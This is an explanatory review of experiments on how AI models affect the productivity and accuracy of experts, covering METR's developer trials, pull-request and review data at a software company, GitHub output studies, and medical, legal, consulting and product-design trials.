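Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, saw a problem with each kind of trial. The test task was a basic web server, which few programmers regularly write, and Copilot had probably learned from many similar programs. The field experiments used real work but counted pull requests, which are bundles of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review before merging them into the product. Developers can raise that count without getting more done by splitting one change into two.

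Becker and his co-authors work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. They recruited 16 experienced developers of well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to carry out 246 tasks that the projects needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The average task took two hours.

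Each developer listed the tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in models, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025. All developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections that reviewers asked for. Because METR fixed the tasks before the coin toss, nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or dividing up the work.

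Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference in average times was 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the researchers adjusted for that using the developers' own forecasts.

Almost nobody expected this. The table shows what each group's estimate implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

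| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect), so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about whether AI would help, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds. Their error is a reason to distrust any claim about productivity gains that rests only on what users say, including claims by chief executives about their own staff.

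### Why the tools slowed them down

METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They knew their projects extremely well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the developers said that AI did worse on such projects. The models also lacked information that contributors had never written down. Finally, the output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code.

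Checking the model's output accounts for only part of the lost time. In the screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output and 4% waiting for it, or about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task. They lost 19 minutes overall, even though the model wrote some of the code. They presumably lost the rest to prompting, idle moments (which were somewhat more common with AI) and redoing by hand what the model had got wrong.

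Sixteen people is a small sample, but each of them worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between people could not produce the result. The small sample does make the interval wide, with a lower end close to no effect. It is a more serious problem for applying the finding elsewhere, because most programmers are not long-standing maintainers of famous projects. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, and thought that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

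Another objection is that the developers had too little practice. Nearly all had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But with groups this small, the study could have missed even a sizeable benefit from practice, and 50 hours is not long to learn a new way of working.

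Measuring only completion time may also have missed some benefits. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have traded speed for ease. They also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, which may reflect more thorough work or unnecessarily long code from the model. METR found no clear evidence either way.

The trial compared experts working alone with experts using a model. METR also made preliminary observations of a model working alone. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these projects, but it typically left out important documentation or tests. In spring 2025, the models did not make the experts faster at this work and were not close to replacing them.

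### The 2026 follow-up

METR began another experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results, based on data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers had taken part in the original trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

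| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign in this table means that tasks took less time. Other accounts use a minus sign for a slowdown. For example, Domenic Denicola, a developer in the original trial, gives its interval in his essay as roughly −40% to −2%.

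Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference. People still cited the larger number as a finding. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost.

METR (2026) called its own data unreliable, mainly because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One said that going back to working without it was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. Some refused to join an experiment that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

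An example shows how much this selection effect could matter. Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take four hours by hand and one that takes twenty. She submits the five shorter tasks to the experiment, where AI reduces their total time by 6%, from 20 hours to 18.8. She leaves out the twenty-hour task and finishes it with an agent in two hours. METR would record a saving of 6%, but her total time would fall by 48%, from 40 hours to 20.8.

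Nobody knows how common such tasks were. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger who writes as TFD used METR's published data to make a rough estimate of their effect. TFD calculated an overall speedup of 6%, rising to 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that it resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the speedup to about 20%. TFD chose those assumptions to produce a high figure, but it may still be too low, because METR observed nothing like a task that shrinks from 20 hours to 2.

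The experiment had other weaknesses. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people who would otherwise have accepted the inconvenience. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

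METR believes that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. This is very plausible given how much the models had improved, but the experiment provides little evidence of how much more AI was helping. The developers' refusal to work without AI is also weak evidence, because the developers in 2025 valued the tools highly too, even though they worked more slowly with them.

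### METR's later measurements

Since then METR has tried methods that do not require people to give up AI. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own staff, all from January 2026, and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven staff. The researcher who ran the study considers this a soft upper limit and expects the true gains to be substantially lower. People with AI may take on work that was not worth doing by hand, such as the interactive dashboard that METR (2026) mentions in a survey of technical workers. Such a dashboard might count as many hours saved under this method while adding very little value.

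METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) provides the most recent result and returned to a set task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

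That is a large improvement between two models released in the same year. It measures what the newer model adds for someone who already has the older one, so it can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown, which METR measured against people working without AI. If most programmers now refuse to work without AI, comparisons between models may be the only randomised evidence that researchers can easily get. These comparisons can help companies decide whether to buy an upgrade, but they don't show how much of the result depends on the expert.

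METR has also studied the pace of model development at a whole company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

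### An order to double output

Researchers who cannot find people willing to work without AI can study the records that companies already keep, but they have to decide what to count. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it. A typical study used five. Even among randomised field experiments that counted merged pull requests, some found no significant change and another found a significant rise, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

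In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a company that sells software to other businesses told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending on the tools, Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that included the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

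The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they began using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. By April 2026, AI was multiplying each developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for everyone at once. Better models, automated reviewing or something unrelated to AI could have caused it, and the researchers could not separate these explanations. They conclude that AI multiplied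 the company's output by a factor of 1.5 to 2.09.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only about 14% and 18%. The 18% estimate was not statistically significant, but both may understate gains that build up over time. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may have raised those developers' output, or they may have already been more productive and so had more work to give to the tools. By the time Opus 4.6 came out, only 36 developers were still working without AI, so this study was also running out of non-users for comparison.

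There was little sign that developers cheated, although a target like this gives them a reason to. Splitting work to raise the count would have made pull requests smaller, but their median size grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the gain. These results don't show whether the extra code was worth having, and some of the extra fixes may have repaired bugs that AI introduced.

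Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase might be due to chance. This difference helps reconcile the study with METR's 2025 trial, whose developers worked on projects that were ten years old on average. The effect also grew with practice, which supports the objection that METR's developers had not used Cursor for long enough, though the models improved over the same months and that could also explain the growth.

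The study gives no sign that the company responded by having fewer people write code. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number per developer roughly doubled, which implies that the number of active developers rose by about half. Some of them may have been managers, who increased their coding more than any other group. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case for AI, so other employers should probably expect less.

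### When people cannot check it all

Pull requests at this company tripled while the number of people reviewing code grew by only half, so each person had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up mostly by having AI review the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
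| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no human colleague reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without review by a human colleague. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

The checking formula shows why a company would be tempted to review less. Suppose a change takes three hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent cuts the writing to 30 minutes, the human time falls from four hours to an hour and a half, a 2.7-fold gain. If the agent's changes are longer and take 90 minutes to review, the gain is only twofold. If nobody reviews them, it is eightfold. As writing gets faster, review takes up more of the remaining time, so the company appears to save more by cutting it.

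None of this showed up in the merged pull requests that the company counted towards its target, or in the obvious signs of poor quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. As He and colleagues say, these measures are crude because they miss customers' problems and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Still, they are evidence against a collapse in quality once people stopped reading everything.

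Much of the human review may never have been very useful. If so, handing it to AI was a real saving and an example of AI replacing people at a particular task. But the same company was increasing its number of reviewers, and among the changes that people still reviewed, those written by AI took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author.

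Other evidence also points to a review backlog. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied more than 10,000 developers in 2025, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes its findings. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. Their reviews took 91% longer, and bugs increased by 9%. Faros benefits if managers believe they need to measure such things, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from other teams in other ways.

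Reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers had used it to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, while far fewer had let it generate comments without a person's involvement. The work of checking can also fall on people who never chose to use AI. Scientific American writes that some open-source projects report poor AI-written submissions taking up their core developers' time.

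### From code to released software

Reviewing is one of several stages between writing code and releasing something people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks output through all of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. The data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover three generations of tools. Autocomplete, such as the original Copilot, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the programmer's own computer, write code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, complete a task on their own and submit a finished pull request.

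Commits, which are saved batches of related changes, rose by about 40% with autocomplete. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The effect was smaller on measures closer to the finished product.

| Output | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
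| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a packaged version of the software that people can install, so it is the closest of these measures to a product. People can truthfully cite this table either to advertise a coding tool, using a number from the top, or to dismiss it, using one from the bottom.

The estimates come from a matched comparison, not a randomised trial. The researchers compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year were probably using AI privately. People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect, so the researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI. They also checked their 40% estimate for autocomplete against the 26% found in the randomised Copilot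 trials, which counted completed tasks rather than commits.

The bottleneck formula explains why a huge gain at one stage of work can produce a small gain in total output. A programmer who spends half her time coding would only double her output even if coding took no time.

How closely real work follows this rule depends on whether extra code can make up for less of everything else. A formula that METR (2026) published in July allows for that:

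**total uplift = [β*g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))**

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster coding has become, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can replace other work. If β is one half and *g* is 10, the total uplift is 1.8 times when σ is close to zero, meaning that code and other work are needed in fixed proportions. It is 3.2 times when σ is 1 and 5.5 times when σ is 2. Two people could therefore agree that AI writes code ten times as fast and still differ by a factor of three on how much more a researcher gets done.

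Demirer and colleagues estimated a similar quantity from their data. They modelled software production as a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as reviewing and deciding what to build. They found that an elasticity of about 0.25 fits the pattern in the table. At that value, more code is a poor substitute for human work at the later stages. If output at one stage rises *A*-fold and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output there is multiplied by

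**[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

The weight θ measures how strongly output at the next stage depends on what it receives from the previous one. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is one half, a 2.8-fold increase in code raises output at the next stage by 24%, and an unlimited increase would raise it by 26%. Once there is plenty of code, more code adds almost nothing to output unless people or machines also get faster at the next stage.

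METR's formula assumes that people move the time they save to wherever it is most useful, while the other assumes that they keep spending it on the same task. If programmers spent their freed hours on reviewing and design, more of the gain would reach the product. That does not seem to have happened with reviewing at the company He and colleagues studied, where the typical reviewer commented on no more changes than before. The company was rewarding people for pull requests, so it isn't surprising that they used the time to write more of them.

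Work stuck in a queue does not explain all of the drop between the top and bottom of the table. Models can write long code that does little, so seventeen times as many lines of code is not seventeen times as much useful work. Releases, on the other hand, can understate the gain. The data record only whether a developer made a release, so a version with three new features counts the same as a version with one. The true gain in finished software could therefore be greater than 30%, but it would be hard to argue that it was anywhere near 180%.

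Better models could ease these limits by needing less review or by taking over the later stages. In the comparison of tools, autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and interactive agents raised them by 20%. Agents that could also test, approve and publish software would work on later stages, where even a modest improvement affects the product directly. But they would also do the work for which companies now most need experts, so the same progress that raised output could replace experts rather than enhance their work.

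Demirer and colleagues looked at new applications in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications had risen sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and less sharply in Google Play, but had changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months had not increased on any of the four, and a growing share of them failed to attract even a modest number of users. Either the additional applications were poor, or people had not yet found them.

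An app store is a poor place to look for the extra demand that could keep programmers employed, because people have limited time for new apps and already have millions to choose from. The study did not cover software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for much of the world's programming. Managers at those companies may have lists of wanted software that go back years.

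## Experiments with doctors, lawyers, consultants and designers

Trials with programmers rarely test the model alone, partly because a real software project has no single right answer to score it against. Medical cases often have a known diagnosis, so medical researchers can compare the doctor alone, the model alone, and the doctor with the model. Their results are a good test of the common claim that an expert with a model does better than either alone. In most of the medical trials that compared all three, doctors did better with the model than without it, but the model alone scored higher than doctors using it.

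### GPT-4 and 50 doctors

Much of the debate goes back to a trial published in 2024 that used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the year before. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine an hour to work through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 of the doctors were fully trained attending physicians and 24 were residents, who are still in training. All of them could use the usual reference works and web searches, and half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, so doctors earned points for weighing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and for choosing sensible next steps.

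Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%. After adjustment the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, but that difference could also be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

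That last result is well known but less certain than it may seem. Its confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points, it is based on a handful of cases, and the researchers wrote the model's prompts themselves, while the doctors had to write their own. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors had prompted the model badly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. These explanations are reasonable, but the trial didn't test any of them.

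### Other tasks, workflows and training

The same group then tried a different kind of task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked through five cases in which they had to decide what to do for the patient, which often involves trade-offs with no single correct answer. This time, doctors who had GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those who didn't, though they also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were almost the same as those of GPT-4 alone.

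In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues changed how doctors and the model worked together by building a version of GPT-4 with instructions to collaborate on a diagnosis. The doctor and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors who saw the model's opinion before giving their own scored 85% on average, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%.

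The new workflow closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between doctors and the model. The remaining difference between the doctor-model pairs and the model alone was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that the doctors made the results worse, but there is also no sign that they improved them.

Training may also help. In a trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those with access to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored about 71%, and those without it scored about 43%. GPT-4o alone scored higher than the doctors who used it. The gain from access was far larger than Goh and colleagues found, but the low score without AI left more room for improvement. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial did not measure how much of the gain came from training.

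*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis whose results agree with these trials. Doctors using language models did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model and the type of case, and the researchers warned of publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results may not have been published.

### Newer models working alone

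A study published in Science in April 2026 tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on records from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes how the researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three moments between the patient's arrival and admission to hospital. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. The o1 preview came out in September 2024, so it was already old when the results appeared.

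Real hospital notes are messier than the written cases in earlier trials, so this was a harder test. But the model worked only from written records, as Smithsonian Magazine points out. Nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined the patients and decided what to write down.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to find more of the information itself. In the company's study, which Science published on 22 October 2026, the system could ask for details of a simulated case, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results came in. Doctors worked through the same cases.

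| Cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 36% (22% without reference materials) | 83% |
| More typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% |

The result in the first row got most of the headlines, but the second row is a better guide to ordinary medicine. Journals publish cases that are rare or confusing, and the doctors in the study were generalists, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). A generalist with such a patient would normally call in a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that Microsoft compared the system with individual doctors, not with specialist teams. The simulation also cannot show whether patients would have recovered sooner.

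Even so, case selection is unlikely to explain a 33-point lead on typical cases. The more important gap for the question of doctors' jobs is that nobody in the comparison used MAI-DxO as an assistant. It therefore doesn't show whether a doctor using the system would score, say, 90%, and add a good deal to its work, or 70%, and make it worse.

### OrthoPilot

*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes OrthoPilot, an agent that assists with diseases and injuries of the bones, joints and muscles. It retrieves scans, laboratory results and notes from the hospital's computers, searches guidelines and research papers, and recommends what to do at each stage from admission to rehabilitation. Researchers at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai and other institutions have tested it both in scored cases and on the wards.

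In the first of three studies, 81 orthopaedic doctors assessed the records of 307 past patients without help, then assessed the same cases a month later with OrthoPilot's answers in front of them. Each case had eleven tasks, made up of four diagnoses at different stages and seven plans or documents.

| Experience | Alone | With OrthoPilot | OrthoPilot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 years | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.0% |
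| 10–24 years | 59.5% | 74.6% | 80.0% |
| 25 years or more | 65.4% | 76.0% | 80.0% |

Every group improved a great deal with OrthoPilot's help, but would have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged. Doctors fell furthest behind the system in diagnosis, where OrthoPilot alone scored 76.4% and doctors who could see its answers averaged between 65% and 68%, depending on experience. The overall averages imply that the most experienced doctors, when they had help, scored between 80.6% and 82.3% on plans and documents. That is about the same as OrthoPilot's 82.1%, so almost all of their shortfall came from diagnosis. The least experienced scored about 75% to 77% on plans and documents, so they fell short on both kinds of task. A doctor can add to a good plan from the system, but with a diagnosis she has to choose between its answer and her own.

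Some features of the study favoured OrthoPilot. Li and colleagues scored the plans by how many expected points they covered, which suits a system that writes thoroughly. OrthoPilot had also learned from records at Ruijin, the hospital that supplied the test cases. Its diagnostic accuracy averaged 72.8% on cases from 60 other hospitals, down from 82.0% on the larger set of Ruijin test cases. The doctors always worked without help first, so some of their improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

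A second study removed that problem by varying the order. Thirty doctors assessed 1,870 complex cases with and without OrthoPilot, at least six weeks apart. Accuracy at admission rose from 65.7% to 77.8% with OrthoPilot. The share of cases in which all four key decisions went well rose from 16.6% to 27.2%. That is a large relative gain, but most cases still had at least one weak decision. The researchers did not report a score for OrthoPilot alone in this study.

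The third study ran in routine care from September 2025 to April 2026. Ruijin Hospital randomly assigned 8,240 inpatients to ordinary treatment or to treatment by doctors who received OrthoPilot's advice before making decisions. Patients in the OrthoPilot group went home sooner, so the hospital treated 13.06 patients per bed over the eight months, 9.7% more than the 11.90 in the other group. Doctors rated the mental demands of their work at 49 with OrthoPilot and 65 without it, on a scale where higher means harder, and nurses spent less time on documentation. Patients in the OrthoPilot group were more satisfied with the information they received but rated the staff's attitude and patience about the same.

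This is much better evidence of practical benefit than a score on written cases. It is also enhancement in one important sense, since the same beds served more people while doctors made every final decision. The trial cannot show that the doctors were necessary, because no patients received treatment from OrthoPilot alone, and giving it to them would have been unethical. Li and colleagues say they don't yet know whether patients stayed healthier after leaving the hospital. The trial covered one hospital, which had helped to build the system, and a hospital with poorer records might gain less.

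### How a pair can score below the model

An expert can misuse a model's advice by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Either mistake lowers the joint score of expert and model, and the same expert can make both.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly, a model diagnoses 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
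|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 48 | 12 |
| Doctor wrong | 32 | 8 |

If she always knew which of them to believe, the pair would get 92 cases right, well above either score. Suppose instead that she accepts the model's answer in half of the 32 cases where only the model is right, and drops her own correct answer in 2 of the 12 cases where only she is right. The pair then gets

**60 + 16 − 2 = 74**

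With the model's help, she gets 14 more cases right than she would alone, but 6 fewer than the model would alone. To match the model while still making those two bad switches, she would have to accept its good advice in 22 of the 32 cases. Real doctors and models often get the same cases wrong, so the pair's best possible score would usually be below 92.

Her habits in this example are realistic. She corrects 16 of her 40 mistakes, or 40%. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists who were wrong at first corrected themselves 35.4% to 47.2% of the time after seeing an AI's advice. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

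If the scores are reversed, so that the doctor gets 80 cases right and the model 60, the pair does better than either alone as long as she accepts more useful suggestions than harmful ones. If she accepts 9 of the 12 useful suggestions and 2 of the 32 harmful ones, the pair gets 87 cases right. Someone who knows the subject better than the model is also more likely to recognise its mistakes.

Bad AI advice can make experts less accurate. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed hospital clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, of an older kind than language models, and the clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to about 62%. Showing them images meant to explain the AI's reasoning did not significantly help. Explanations may even make people trust AI too much. *AI Consilium* describes another study in which a model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis,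 although some of them contained errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that average accuracy can rise even while doctors trust a model too much.

A language model's errors can mislead even doctors who have had AI training. In a second trial, Qazi and colleagues gave AI-trained doctors advice from a language model and planted errors in half of the cases. These doctors scored about 14 points lower than those who saw only correct advice.

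People's reliance also changes as they get used to a system. If it makes mistakes early on, they may ignore it later when it is right. If it is usually right, they may stop looking closely. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people took such changes into account. They divide the total effect at any given time into two parts:

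**total effect = effect of first use + effect of getting used to it**

If a tool raises accuracy by 8 points when a doctor first sees it, but accuracy then falls by 5 points as the doctor gets used to it, a hospital that keeps the tool gains only 3 points. A one-hour experiment would measure a gain close to 8 points. The change with experience can also be positive, if doctors learn when to trust the system. Most of the trials with language models were too short to measure this change, so they may have underestimated what practised users can do.

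### Management consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) is the best-known demonstration of over-reliance outside medicine. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. In one set of 18 tasks, the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, which included naming it, picking a market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher.

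The researchers designed another task to make the model fail. Consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with managers. The spreadsheet seemed to give a clear answer, but details in the interviews showed that it was misleading. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those using GPT-4 and only 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it. Graders found AI users' recommendations better written, even when they were wrong, and a client might well have found them more convincing too.

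The researchers use "jagged frontier" to mean the uneven boundary between what a model can and cannot do. A model can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. A consultant who has just watched GPT-4 write an excellent press release has little reason to expect it to misread a spreadsheet.

Neither part of the experiment shows whether the consultants were necessary. On the shoe tasks, many of them kept much of the model's text, so some of the improvement was GPT-4's own work. On the brand task, consultants who worked without the model clearly did better, but the researchers chose that task because GPT-4 would fail at it. They did not measure how much of a consultant's ordinary work is like that, and the share has certainly changed since 2023. Current models would probably read the interviews correctly. Later models' mistakes may be rarer and harder to find,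 which could make an expert less useful on average without making over-reliance any safer.

### Legal work

The main published trials of language models in legal work have used students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave 60 law students at the University of Minnesota four tasks, including drafting a contract and writing a memo to a client. GPT-4 reduced the time they needed by 12% to 32%, depending on the task, but improved the quality of their work only slightly, and not on every task.

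Newer tools had larger effects. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 students either o1-preview or Vincent AI, a legal product that searches a library of real sources before it answers. Productivity, measured as the quality of the work divided by the time it took, rose on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The students who used o1-preview also wrote stronger analysis, but their work contained more invented facts or sources. Those who used Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

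These trials compared students alone with students using a model. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) came closer to a full comparison by also testing GPT-4 alone on law school exams. GPT-4 helped students with multiple-choice questions but not significantly with essays. With carefully written prompts, GPT-4 alone did better than both the average student working without it and the average student using it.

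The pattern is the same as in medicine, but it is weaker evidence about experts because the participants were students. A practising lawyer might catch errors that a student would miss, and might also gain less because she already knows what a standard contract looks like. The trials probably overstate the time a whole law firm would save, because they did not count the time a senior lawyer spends checking the citations in a junior's draft. Ruling out one invented case may take half an hour.

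### Product design

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do but do not usually design it. Half of each group used Figma Make, a tool that turns a written request into a working prototype of an app, and the other half edited by hand. Stewart and her co-authors work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

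The participants converted a social media app to dark colours, added an item to a menu and built a panel of comments that opened with a click. Each had a picture of the finished design to copy.

| | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on all three tasks | 7.5 minutes (17%) | 22.8 minutes (35%) |
| Time saved on the comment panel | 7.7 minutes (26%) | 15 minutes |
| Change in the share who finished the panel | +2 points (could be chance) | +38 points |

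Designers saved time only on the hardest task. Their overall saving of 17% barely reached statistical significance, and a second analysis reduced it to about 3 minutes, which could easily be due to chance. The times also include only people who finished. The tool allowed more product managers to finish the panel, so the two groups of finishers may have differed in ability, which could distort the estimates in either direction. Figma Make sometimes failed to produce an editable design, which slowed users down. A more reliable version might save more time.

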